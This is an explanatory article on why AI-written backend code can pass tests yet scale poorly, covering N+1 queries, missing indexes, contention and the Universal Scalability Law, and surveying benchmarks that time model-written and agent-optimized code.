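# Backend code written by AI models: performance and scalability failures, and the oversight needed to avoid them

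## How backend code can work and still not scale

The backend of an application is the part that runs on servers. When someone opens a list of past orders in a shopping app, the phone or browser (the front end) sends a request to a server. A program there checks who sent the request, applies the shop's rules, reads the orders from a database and sends them back. Backend code covers the interfaces that accept such requests, the business logic behind them, and the databases and queues that hold the data. Systems programming produces the software that backends run on, such as databases, compilers and operating systems.

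Large language models now write a good deal of backend code, often as coding agents, which edit files, run commands and tests, and revise their work in a loop. This code can pass every test and still run slowly, or break down as the amount of data or the number of users or machines grows. Human programmers made the same mistakes long before language models existed, so the terms for them are old and fairly settled.

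Ordinary functional tests miss these faults because they check only whether the code returns the expected output for a chosen input. A test of the order list might create three orders in an empty database, request the list and check that three orders come back. It passes whether the code takes two milliseconds or four. Even a test that measured time would give only one number for one size of data, which Use The Index, Luke, a reference site on database indexing, calls "just a single data point on a scalability chart". Measuring how running time grows requires timing the code at several data sizes.

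In *Performance analysis of AI-generated code*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GitHub Copilot, Copilot Chat, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder write a function that splits a number into its prime factors. The study was first submitted in March 2025, and all four tools are far behind the frontier models of late 2026. All four solutions were correct, but they tried divisors up to the number itself, while the human reference solution stops near the square root. For the prime 97, that means roughly 96 divisions instead of 9, a difference too small to show up in any test. For the prime 1,000,003, it means about a million instead of a thousand.

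That is a bad growth rate, meaning that the work grows faster with the size of the input than the task requires. Functional tests also miss two other kinds of defect. Code can have a large constant overhead, doing far too much work for each request, though no more as the system grows. A design can also fail to benefit from extra machines because they wait for each other or for something they all share. It matters which defect the code has, because changing a few lines may remove a constant overhead, while a design that cannot use more machines may have to be replaced.

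### Latency, throughput and load

Latency is the time between a request and its response. Throughput is the number of requests a system completes in a given time, written X = N/T in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008). A server works on many requests at once, so neither figure can be calculated from the other alone. Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, connects them: the average number of requests in progress equals throughput multiplied by the average time requests spend in the system. If a server averages 20 requests in progress and each takes a tenth of a second, it completes 200 a second.

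Averages hide the slowest requests, so engineers also track tail latency, commonly the 99th percentile. This is the time within which 99 out of 100 requests finish.

Latency and throughput mean little without a stated load. In *DDIA 2nd Edition Excerpt*, part of their textbook on data systems, Kleppmann and Riccomini (2026) define scalability as a system's ability to cope with increased load. They consider it meaningless to call a system scalable without saying which load grows and how. They compare a system that handles 100,000 requests a second of 1 kB each with one that handles three requests a minute of 2 GB each. The two systems would look nothing alike, although both move 100 MB a second. They also say that an architecture that suits one level of load is unlikely to cope with ten times as much.

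The same authors argue that in a new product with few users, work on hypothetical scale is wasted effort at best, and at worst locks the team into an inflexible design. Failure to scale is therefore a defect only against a load that somebody expects. For example, a full table scan is fine if the table will never hold more than 50 rows.

A load test measures how a system behaves under expected load. The standard glossary definition, which the testing company imbus reproduces, covers low, typical and peak usage. In practice, a program simulates many clients, sends requests at a controlled rate, and records latency, throughput and errors.

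### The N+1 query problem

Suppose a page lists 100 orders, each with the name of the customer who placed it, and the database keeps orders and customers in separate tables. The obvious program fetches the orders with one query, then loops through them and fetches each order's customer with another query. That makes 101 queries, or N+1 for N orders. If each takes 1 ms, the page takes about 101 ms. A better program collects the customer IDs from the orders and fetches all the customers with a single second query. The two queries take about 2 ms in total, or slightly more because the second returns 100 rows.

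Most of that millisecond is travel time between the application server and the database. Phabricator's *Performance*, a guide for contributors to that software-development suite, assumes a database 1 to 2 ms away, so 100 queries in series take at least 100 to 200 ms, even if the database answers each one instantly. The guide's batched version always runs two queries, however many objects the page shows.

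The loop is easy to write by accident. Many backends use an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that turns operations on program objects into database queries. A line of code that reads the customer's name from an order looks as if it only reads a field in memory, but the library runs a query.

The extra 99 ms per request also cuts the backend's capacity about fiftyfold. A backend usually keeps a fixed pool of database connections, and each request occupies one while it works. With 20 connections, Little's law gives a limit of about 198 requests a second for the loop (20 / 0.101 s) and 10,000 for the batched version (20 / 0.002 s). The database answers about 20,000 queries a second in both cases, but the loop uses 101 of them per page, where the batched version uses two. The loop's pages are also more likely to be slow. If one query in a hundred is randomly delayed, about 2% of the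 batched pages will include a delayed query, against 64% of the looped ones (1 − 0.99^101).

With three orders in the test database, the loop runs four queries and the batched version runs two, a difference of 2 ms that nobody notices. Testing on SQLite can hide even that. *Many Small Queries Are Efficient In SQLite* (Willison, 2017) points out that SQLite runs inside the application's own process, with no network in between, so 200 queries are just 200 fast function calls if they use an index or touch small tables. The N+1 pattern may therefore be harmless in an application that runs on SQLite in production. But a team that tests on SQLite and deploys on a networked database won't see in its tests the network delay that makes the loop slow.

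When the page is limited to 100 orders, the loop does a large but constant amount of work, running 101 queries whether the shop has stored a thousand orders or ten million. If the page instead lists every order, the number of queries grows with the number of stored orders, so the same loop scales badly.

### Index lookup and full table scan

A single missing index can also cause a bad growth rate. Suppose the backend has to find one customer by e-mail address. Without an index on that column, the database does a full table scan, reading every row and comparing the address. The work is proportional to the number of rows n, written O(n). This notation leaves out constant factors and shows only how the work grows.

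An index is a sorted copy of one or more columns with references back to the full rows. Databases commonly arrange it as a B-tree, a tree of small sorted nodes in which every path from the root to the bottom has the same length. A lookup starts at the root, finds the first entry at least as large as the search value, follows that entry's reference to a node on the next level, and repeats until it reaches the bottom. Each extra level multiplies the number of entries the tree can hold, so the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the number of rows, O(log n). In *The Search Tree (B-Tree) Makes the Index Fast*, the database consultant Winand gives the example of a tree with four entries per node, which holds 256 entries in four levels and 1,048,576 in ten. Real nodes often hold hundreds of entries, and real indexes on millions of rows have four or five levels.

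If the table grows from 100 rows to 1,000,000, the scan reads 10,000 times as many rows, while the lookup in Winand's toy tree goes from four levels to ten. If reading a row takes a tenth of a microsecond, each request's scan takes 10 microseconds on the small table and 100 milliseconds on the large one. During that time, the processor or disk doing the scan is unavailable to other requests.

SQLite's *Query Planning* estimates that an indexed lookup in a table of 10 million rows is about a million times faster than a full table scan. (Counting the steps of a binary search gives a figure closer to 430,000, but the rough scale is what matters.) An index that also contains the output column adds a constant-factor gain, roughly doubling the speed by saving a second lookup. The document treats this as a refinement, and for most queries few people would notice the difference between one microsecond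 and two.

Small test data hides a missing index. PostgreSQL's *Examining Index Usage* calls very small test data sets "especially fatal" for checking whether queries use indexes. A hundred rows probably fit in one disk page, the unit in which the database reads from storage, and no query plan can be faster than reading one page. At that size the database is right to ignore an index, and a missing one doesn't slow the query. A model-written rewrite of SQLite, discussed later, scanned whole tables where the original uses an index lookup.

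An index can also exist but do little to speed up a query. Stanford CS145's course material *B+Tree Indexes* gives the example of a search on the lower-cased form of a name when the index stores the name as typed. The database cannot use the tree to narrow the search, so it scans instead. The order of the columns in an index also matters. A telephone directory sorted by surname, then street, then first name is little help in finding every Anna Smith, because the reader has to go through all the Smiths. *Use The Index, Luke* tested this effect with two indexes over the same three columns in different orders. On a small volume of data, queries took under a tenth of a second with either index. With 100 times as much data, the query took a little more than twice as long as before with the well-ordered index, and 20 times as long, over a second, with the badly ordered one.

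In a follow-up, *Performance Impacts of System Load*, Winand kept the data at its largest volume and raised the number of simultaneous queries to 25. The query now took up to 32 seconds with the badly ordered index and well under two with the other. The execution plans, the database's descriptions of how it will run a query, looked almost identical for the two indexes apart from the conditions attached to each step, so a reviewer who checked only that the query used an index would have approved both.

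### Contention, coordination and the Universal Scalability Law

The usual way to serve more users is to add servers, but this does little to speed up a single slow query. In *Response Time, Throughput and Horizontal Scalability*, Winand compares adding servers to widening a highway, which lets more cars through but doesn't make them go faster. It should still raise throughput. In the ideal case, called linear scalability, twice as many machines handle twice the load at the same latency.

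Contention and coordination limit how well backend code scales. Contention occurs when requests queue for something that only one of them can use at a time, such as a lock or a single database row that every purchase updates. Coordination consists of the messages that machines exchange to keep their copies of shared data consistent. It grows faster than the number of machines because it can involve every pair. Going from 20 machines to 40 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 780.

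The performance analyst Neil Gunther combined both effects in a formula, the Universal Scalability Law. As Gunther, in *How to Quantify Scalability*, presents it, with a and b here in place of his Greek letters, the capacity of N machines relative to one machine is

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

where a measures contention and b measures coordination. If both are zero, capacity rises in a straight line. If only b is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, and capacity approaches a ceiling of 1/a however many machines join. If b is above zero, capacity reaches a maximum at N = √((1 − a)/b) and then falls.

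Suppose a = 0.04 and b = 0.0024, values chosen for easy arithmetic, and one machine handles 1,000 requests a second. The maximum is then at √(0.96/0.0024) = 20 machines.

| Machines | Ideal, requests/s | Contention only (b = 0) | Contention and coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 4,310 | 4,139 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,353 | 6,345 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 11,364 | 7,485 |
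| 40 | 40,000 | 15,625 | 6,345 |
| 80 | 80,000 | 19,231 | 4,139 |

Going from 20 machines to 40 lowers throughput by about 15%, to exactly the level of 10 machines. At five machines, where a cautious team might stop testing, the two right-hand columns differ by only 4%.

The sizes of a and b depend largely on how the software uses shared data. Gunther places read-only queries in the ideal class and tasks that need locks in the contention class. Online reservations and updates to database records fall in the worst class, where both a and b are above zero. A slow query can also make contention worse. If each request holds a lock for 1 ms, at most 1,000 requests a second can pass through that lock. If the code runs a table scan while it holds the lock, and the scan has grown to 100 ms, the limit is ten requests a second, and adding servers does not raise it.

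The law has limits as a diagnostic tool. Engineers get a and b by fitting the formula to measured throughput. Gunther recommends using at least six data points, and he says the fitted values do not identify what to fix. An article in the Web Performance Calendar advises programmers who see falling throughput to look for point-to-point exchange between workers, rather than queues. That is a sensible place to start, but a server that runs short of memory and keeps swapping data to disk can produce the same falling curve, according to Gunther's 2008 paper.

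### Telling the defects apart with a load test

A load test can separate the three kinds of defect if it varies one quantity at a time. For the order page, a team could use one client and grow the database from 100 orders to 10,000 and then 1,000,000. Next it could keep the database at a realistic size and raise the number of clients, say from 1 to 80. Finally it could add application servers and clients in proportion, to keep the load on each server constant.

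| Defect | More data, one client | More clients, same machines | More machines, same load on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large constant cost | Latency is high but flat | Throughput levels off early | Throughput rises until the database is full |
| Bad growth rate | Latency climbs with the data | Throughput levels off, and at a lower level with more data | Throughput may rise, but each request stays slow |
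| Design that more machines do not help | Latency often looks healthy | Throughput levels off or falls | Throughput levels off or falls |

The N+1 page with 20 connections would take about 101 ms at every data size. As clients increased, throughput would rise to 198 requests a second at 20 clients and then level off. At 40 clients, each request would take about 202 ms, half of it spent waiting for a connection. A missing index would show up in the data-size run as soon as the table outgrew a few disk pages. A badly placed lock would not, because a single client never has to wait for another to release it, so a design that will fail can still pass a test that varies only data size. Adding clients on one server can expose the lock, but a full connection pool also makes throughput level off, so the run with added machines is needed to tell them apart.

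Averages are not enough for any of these runs. Hack MySQL's *Learn MySQL Performance 3* lists a rising 95th or 99th percentile response time, more timeouts and falling throughput among the signs that a database is near its limit. Counting the queries behind each request also helps, because a count of 101 immediately identifies the N+1 loop on any hardware.

PostgreSQL's documentation warns that made-up test values distort the statistics the database uses to choose a query plan if they are all very similar, completely random or inserted in sorted order. Those statistics also change as a table grows. SQLite's *The Next-Generation Query Planner* explains that client/server databases may therefore switch to a different plan for an unchanged query, usually a better one but sometimes a slower one. If latency jumps suddenly between two data sizes, it is worth checking the execution plan before rewriting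 the code.

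## Controlled tests of how fast model-written code runs

In a controlled test of speed, researchers give several models the same programming task, discard the programs that return wrong answers, and time the rest on one machine. *EffiBench* (Huang, Qing et al., 2024) did this with 42 models and 1,000 Python problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practice for job interviews. It compared the models' correct solutions to each problem with a top-rated human solution from the site's forum. Correct solutions by GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, took 3.12 times as long to run as the human solutions on average, and 13.89 times as long in the worst case.

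An average over correct solutions can make a weak model look better than it is, because the model solves mostly easy problems, where solutions differ less in speed. That may be why StarCoder2-15B, a small open model, did better than GPT-4 on this measure, at 2.59 times the reference.

The early benchmarks also often failed to distinguish fast code from slow. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined EffiBench and three similar collections, which give each task an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. The researchers ran both solutions 30 times on the collections' own tests. The supposedly faster one was measurably faster in only 94 of 1,538 tasks (6.11%).

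They then read 308 of the remaining pairs by hand. In 99, the "fast" version contained no meaningful improvement. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the fast versions for EffiBench. In the other 209, the fast version had a better algorithm or data structure, but the test inputs were too small or too simple for it to matter. A tie on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model writes efficient code. The finding does not invalidate GPT-4's figure of 3.12, which compares its code with the ordinary solutions, although EffiBench timed each program only once.

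### Causes of slowness in older models

The prime-factor function described earlier was one of hundreds of slow programs that Li and colleagues sorted by cause. They tested Copilot, Copilot Chat running on GPT-4.1, and versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder with about seven billion parameters each. The prompts gave a function's name, parameters and comments but didn't ask for speed. On EvalPerf, a set of 118 tasks with heavy inputs, 74 of Copilot's 103 correct programs ran significantly slower than the best reference solution, as did 82 of Copilot Chat's 109. The researchers found four root causes and divided them into eleven narrower ones.

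| Root cause | Narrower causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient function calls | Slow library functions, excessive recursion, needless helper functions | Drawing a random decimal and converting it to an integer, when the library can draw an integer directly |
| Inefficient loops | String concatenation, nested loops, creating objects on every pass | Building a long string with "+", which makes a new string each time |
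| Inefficient algorithms | Missed mathematical shortcuts, poor conditional logic | Adding up an arithmetic series term by term instead of using the formula |
| Poor use of the language | Ignored built-in features, unused variables, costly exception handling | Working out the size of a complex number by hand instead of calling the built-in function |

Slow library functions and missed mathematical shortcuts made up over 70% of the cases. A slow library function usually adds a constant overhead, but a missed shortcut can make the running time grow faster with input size. One program found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. For 1,000,000 and 1, that takes about a million subtractions, while the usual method takes one division.

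### Differences between programming languages

*EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to six languages, using 623 programming-contest problems. It favored problems published after October 2023 because models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. Each correct solution's score is the expert's running time divided by the model's, capped at 1, and wrong answers score zero. The expert time is that of the fastest accepted solution available. Where a language lacked a human solution, OpenAI's o3-mini translated one from another language.

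Qwen3-32B scored highest of 26 models, at what the paper describes as about 62% of human efficiency. That score also depends on correctness, because each unsolved problem counts as zero. Qwen3-32B solved 70% of the problems, so its correct programs averaged about 88% of expert speed (0.622 / 0.704). Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most problems, 79%, but its correct programs averaged only 60% of expert speed.

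The same division gives a clearer comparison of languages for the two models with results in all six.

| Language | DeepSeek-R1, all problems | DeepSeek-R1, correct programs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 67% | 90% | 52% | 90% |
| Ruby | 64% | 93% | 49% | 92% |
| JavaScript | 63% | 89% | 50% | 86% |
| C++ | 61% | 81% | 45% | 80% |
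| Go | 60% | 82% | 43% | 81% |
| Java | 52% | 71% | 46% | 82% |

Both models' code came closer to expert speed in Python, Ruby and JavaScript than in C++, Go and Java, and wrong answers do not explain the difference. Qing and colleagues suggest that models may have learned better optimization strategies for widely used scripting languages, but they did not test this. They also classified the causes of slow code for three models, and attributed 37% of GPT-4o's cases, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 28% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to a poor choice of algorithm. Most of the rest came from repeated computation and clumsy implementation.

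### PerfCodeBench

Contest problems mainly reward the choice of algorithm. The speed of a database or a parser also depends on how data moves through the processor's caches and how the program divides work among cores. *PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) tested this kind of code, drawing on public projects such as the database engine DuckDB, the storage engine RocksDB, the web server nginx and the JSON parser simdjson.

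Each task contains a correct but slow baseline, a faster reference, an automatic correctness check and a program that times all versions in the same way. The researchers varied features of their task templates, such as input size and data density, to produce more than 8,000 candidates. They kept a task only if it compiled and ran, its correctness check worked, and its reference was faster than the baseline. They also limited near-duplicates and removed tasks with unstable timings. This left 1,854 tasks, 59% of them in C++ and the rest in C, Go, Java, Python and CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming graphics processors (GPUs).

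In one task, a program has to match each event in a time-ordered list with the latest earlier entry in a second time-ordered list. The baseline runs a new binary search for every event and takes 976 ms. Because both lists are in order, the reference solution needs only one pass through them and takes 89 ms. GPT-5.4's version takes 62 ms.

Each model had to optimize the baseline code in a single answer, without running or revising its work. The prompt included the baseline, gave the model the role of a performance engineer and required a complete replacement file. A coding agent would normally compile its code before submitting it, so these results probably understate what an agent based on the same model could do. They also provide little evidence about the code a model writes when nobody has asked for speed.

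The main measure is correctness-gated relative efficiency (CGRE), the share of the gap between baseline and reference that a correct program closes:

CGRE = correct × clamp((T_base − T_model) / (T_base − T_ref), 0, 1)

Here "correct" is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, T is the median running time, and "clamp" limits the score to between 0 and 1. If the baseline takes 10 s, the expert's code 2 s and the model's code 4 s, the score is (10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. The model's code saves three quarters as much time as the expert's, but still takes twice as long to run. A correct program that takes 1 s scores 1, the same as one that matches the expert's time. A program that takes 12 s scores 0, as does any wrong program.

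The table shows seven of the 20 models. The last column is an estimate, obtained by multiplying the second and fourth columns.

| Model | Correct and runnable | Faster than baseline | Reference or better, comparable tasks | Reference or better, all tasks (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 59.6% | 61.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.6% | 65.8% | 43.2% | 30% |
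| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.4% | 62.1% | 32.8% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.5% | 51.1% | 48.0% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.6% | 23.7% | 40.1% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.9% | 3.3% | 52.1% | 2% |

The paper's main result is that GPT-5, the strongest model, matches or beats the reference on only 61.6% of comparable tasks. Its share of all tasks must be lower, because any program that matches the reference also beats the baseline, and GPT-5 beat the baseline on only 59.6% of all tasks. If the comparable tasks are those with a correct, runnable answer, GPT-5 reached the reference on about 38% of all tasks (0.616 × 0.618). A broader definition would raise this estimate, but the paper's other rates rule out anything much above 50%.

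Nearly all correct programs from the leading models beat the baseline, including 94% of GPT-5.4's and 96% of GPT-5's. These models lost most of their points to code that did not compile, crashed or returned a wrong result. An agent can often find and fix such errors by running the code. Rates as low as Kimi K2.6's probably reflect malformed answers as well as bad code, since the model had to return a whole source file inside a JSON object.

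A model can match the reference without matching an expert, because some references leave room for large speedups. In a Python task that picks the highest-scoring items from a list, the baseline took 11.8 s and the reference took 1.07 s. GPT-5.4's program took 0.029 s, 37 times faster than the reference. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed some of the benchmark's baselines and references instead of taking them directly from an existing project.

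GPU code was by far the weakest area. Of the benchmark's roughly 125 CUDA tasks, GPT-5.4 solved three, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 15 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the six models compared, solved 23. GPT-5.4's three correct programs earned no efficiency credit. A fast GPU program has to split its work among thousands of threads, coordinate them and place data in the right kind of memory, which is hard to get right without a trial run. Some of the failures may come from the test itself, because in one published example, a matrix transpose, the reference solution also ran out of time.

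Jing and colleagues also name parallel programs on ordinary processors as a weak area, but the size of that weakness is unclear because they report scores only by language and by processor type. Six strong models averaged 45% correct answers in C, against 75% to 86% in C++, Go, Java and Python. The models' efficiency scores in those last four languages were almost equal, at 69% to 72%, so the gap between scripting and compiled languages in EffiBench-X did not reappear with these newer models and different tasks.

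### Parallel Julia code on a supercomputer

In *Generated, Parallel, Scalable?*, Bantel, Roth and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model Qwen3-Coder-Next as coding agents to write parallel programs in Julia, a language for scientific computing. The agents could look up documentation and execute code in a sandbox, and were told to run scaling experiments and use the results to improve their code. The researchers then ran the finished programs on a supercomputer, keeping each problem at a fixed size while increasing the number of cores, up to 192 on one machine and 384 on two.

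The agents solved three problems: approximating π, multiplying two matrices, and Cholesky decomposition, which splits a matrix into a triangular matrix and its mirror image. They wrote each solution in several styles. With Base.Threads, threads share the memory of one machine. With MPI.jl, separate processes exchange messages. With Dagger.jl, the program defines tasks and their dependencies, and the library schedules the tasks and assigns them to processors. The table covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

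| Problem | Base.Threads and MPI.jl | Dagger.jl |
|---|---|---|
| Approximating π | Almost ideal scaling | Good scaling at first, then growing overhead |
| Matrix multiplication | Reasonable scaling with MPI.jl on two machines | Little or no scaling on two machines; on one machine, Opus 4.7's program failed beyond 32 threads |
| Cholesky decomposition | Ran on up to 192 threads, with little gain beyond about 64; limited scaling on two machines | Deadlocks at 24 tasks (GPT-5.5) and 32 (Opus 4.7) on one machine; limited scaling on two |

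The structure of the problems explains much of this. To approximate π, each core adds up its own part of an area, and the cores communicate only to combine their totals. In Universal Scalability Law terms, contention and coordination are both close to zero. For matrix multiplication, the program has to hand out blocks of the matrices and collect partial results. In Cholesky decomposition, many blocks also can't be computed until others are finished, and a deadlock occurs if tasks end up waiting for each other forever.

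The agents' design choices also affected performance. For matrix multiplication on one machine, GPT-5.5 started the tasks, kept a list of them and waited for them to finish. Opus 4.7 had Dagger.jl track the dependencies between all the blocks, which added overhead and probably caused the program to hang. On two machines, both agents relied on this tracking, and neither program scaled. The agents also tended to use familiar methods, such as moving data by hand, when the library offered its own way to distribute it.

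The agents' own tests could not reveal most of these problems. All the programs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed their correctness checks, but those checks used small inputs and at most four threads or processes, in a sandbox without many cores or a second machine. Opus 4.7 tested more thoroughly than GPT-5.5, yet its Dagger.jl programs mostly did worse. Bantel and colleagues suggest that it may have tuned them too closely to the sandbox. The logs show that the agents adjusted their code after each benchmark run but made little attempt to work out how task size and the number of workers would affect the overhead. Qwen3-Coder-Next often tested on very small problems, and its programs failed at the sizes used for the scaling runs.

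The study is small, and each agent wrote each program only once. There was also no expert-written version for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the poor scaling came from Dagger.jl itself. The test settings may also have contributed, since the 16,384 by 16,384 matrices were split into blocks of 2,048 by 2,048, leaving only 64 blocks for as many as 192 cores.

### Late-2026 models and code written without a request for speed

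The newest results come from *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026), which finished timing model-written code on November 4, 2026. It tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The models wrote code in seven languages, with one attempt per task and no chance to run the code. The tasks were 99 LeetCode problems, chosen because human solutions to them vary widely in speed, and ten heavier programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a public collection for comparing languages.

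GPT-6 Astra wrote the fastest code overall. On tasks that both solved, the other models' correct programs took on average 1.1 to 1.6 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's on the LeetCode problems and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on the heavier programs. The researchers found no suitable set of human solutions, so it is unclear from these results whether the best models now match experts. The results do show room for improvement, because even GPT-6 Astra's programs took 1.73 times as long on the LeetCode problems, and 1.52 times as long on the heavier ones, as the fastest correct program that any of the 13 models wrote for the same task. Part of that gap is luck, since the best of 13 attempts will usually beat any single one.

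Newer models wrote faster code than their predecessors from the same company. On the heavier programs, Claude Opus 4.8's code took 3.91 times as long as the fastest version, Claude Opus 5.5's took 1.76 times as long, and GPT-5.5's took 1.89 times as long. Across companies, general ability is a poor guide to how fast a model's code runs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen current models and found that more capable ones wrote more secure and maintainable code, but not more efficient code. Rua and colleagues likewise found no statistically reliable link between the share of problems a model solved and the speed of its solutions.

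These figures are the best available evidence on what current models write when nobody mentions speed, because the prompts described only the problem, the language and the required input and output. EffiBench and the study by Li and colleagues provide similar evidence for older models. But models may do better on these tasks than on everyday work. LeetCode problems usually state how large the input can be, which is a clue to the algorithm needed. PerfArena's problems and many of their fastest solutions are public, so Rua and colleagues warn that a model may have memorized an efficient answer.

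The human reference solutions are a demanding standard. Qing and colleagues describe theirs as "an optimized gold standard rather than average human performance". A model that falls short of it may still write faster code than a typical programmer, but none of these tests measured typical programmers' code.

For backend work, the largest limitation of these tests is the kind of task they use. A LeetCode solution doesn't query a networked database or compete with other users for a lock, so it cannot have an N+1 loop, a missing index or a badly placed lock. PerfCodeBench includes code from database engines, but only as small programs that run on one machine. PerfArena's timings come from a single computer with two processor cores, which is too small to show how code behaves on a large server.

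## Tests of agents asked to speed up existing software

Three benchmarks from 2025, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, test AI models on real software projects instead of small, self-contained programs. A coding agent receives a project's whole repository, meaning its source code and tests, and a workload, which is a slow script that uses the project. The agent must edit the repository to make the workload run faster without changing how the project behaves. Its target is the speedup a human expert achieved in the project's history. The agent does not see the expert's change, called the reference patch, and may take a different approach.

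These agents can time their changes and try again, unlike the models in PerfCodeBench. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) allowed each agent three hours and up to 100 actions per task.

### How the benchmarks build and score their tasks

GSO has 102 tasks from ten codebases. According to the project's repository, GSO (2025), a language model first picks out past changes that look like performance improvements. The pipeline then identifies the library functions that each change affects, generates performance tests for them, and runs the tests to see whether the expert's version is faster. *GSO*, by Shetty, Jain and colleagues, reports that about 60% of the tasks require edits outside Python, and *PerfAgent* (2026) lists the other languages as Cython, C, C++ and Rust.

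In GSO, the agent sees one example test, but its result depends on hidden tests. On the leaderboard, an agent solves a task if its patch passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the speedup that human developers achieved. The main score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks the agent solves with one attempt at each.

SWE-Perf has 140 tasks, drawn from pull requests that made code in nine repositories faster. It uses each project's existing unit tests to check correctness and measure time. The instructions name the functions to optimize, so the agent doesn't have to find them. The benchmark reports whether a patch can be applied, whether it is correct and how much time it saves. *SWE-Opt* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that the unit tests were not designed to reveal differences in speed, and this turned out to be a serious weakness.

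SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks from nine Python libraries for data analysis and scientific computing, including NumPy and pandas. Ma and colleagues searched for pull requests about performance and dropped any that changed tests, because those might also change what the software does. They required at least one existing test to run the edited code. They then wrote a slow workload for each task by hand, which took nearly 200 hours, and kept a task only if the expert's edit cut the running time by more than twice the standard deviation of the measurements.

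Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote workloads after being shown the expert's patch. On 47% of them, the patch brought no significant speedup, which means the model often failed to write a test that exposed a slowdown even when it could see the fix.

### The speedup ratio and the harmonic mean

SWE-fficiency scores each task by the speedup ratio, the agent's speedup divided by the expert's:

speedup ratio = (T_original / T_agent) / (T_original / T_expert) = T_expert / T_agent

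If the original code runs in 10 s, the expert's version in 2 s and the agent's in 4 s, the expert's speedup is 5 and the agent's is 2.5, so the ratio is 0.5. The ratio is 1 when the agent matches the expert and higher when the agent's patch is faster. On PerfCodeBench's scale, which is based on time saved, the same times give a score of 0.75.

An agent that submits nothing or breaks a test gets the ratio for unchanged code, which is 2/10 = 0.2 in this example. The score for failure is therefore lower when the expert's speedup is larger. If the expert made the workload 100 times faster, a failed patch scores 0.01.

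The benchmark combines the ratios with a harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio. Suppose an agent matches the expert on nine tasks and scores 0.1 on the tenth. The ordinary average is 0.91, but the harmonic mean is 10 / (9 + 10) = 0.53, because the tenth task contributes more than half of the sum. Since 1/ratio is the running time of the agent's code relative to the expert's, the agent's code takes 1.9 times as long on average. If the tenth score were 0.001, the harmonic mean would be about 0.01.

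### Scores at launch and in 2026

When GSO came out in May 2025, no model solved as many as 5% of the tasks in one attempt. Claude 4 did best, and GPT-4o solved none. On SWE-fficiency, GPT-5 led in November 2025 with a score of 0.150, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 0.098.

Later publications give a higher figure for SWE-fficiency. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by agents in public repositories, cites a result of under 0.23. Ma and Reddi (2026) cite the same figure in *SWE-fficiency*, a blog post about the benchmark. The difference most likely comes from a newer model. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the first round of tests, later scored 0.225.

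GPT-5's score of 0.15 is low because the harmonic mean gives so much weight to the worst results. It does not mean that GPT-5 usually achieved 15% of the expert's speedup. Its patches were faster than the expert's on 46% of the tasks, and faster than the original code but not the expert's on another 32%. Only 4% were correct but slower than the original, and 18% broke tests.

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the public results up to April 30, 2026. The table shows six of the eight models that appeared on both leaderboards.

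| Model | GSO, tasks solved | SWE-fficiency, official score | SWE-fficiency, median ratio | SWE-fficiency, tasks faster than expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.993 | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.497 | 8% |

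On a typical SWE-fficiency task, the best models of early 2026 already matched the expert. Their official scores were far below 1 because of a few very bad results. Across the eight models, each model's ten worst tasks out of 498 accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its score. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for a third of the weight, and removing it would raise the model's score from 0.225 to about 0.34.

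When Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with a limit on how much one task could count, six of the eight models changed rank, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. A score that heavily penalizes rare failures may suit a team that plans to merge patches with little review, but a team that times every patch before using it would learn more from the median.

GPT-5 beat the expert on 46% of SWE-fficiency's tasks but solved only 7% of GSO's. GSO is probably harder for two reasons. Its hidden tests cover more than the example the agent sees, whereas SWE-fficiency times the same workload it gives the agent. More of GSO's tasks also require large changes in languages such as C.

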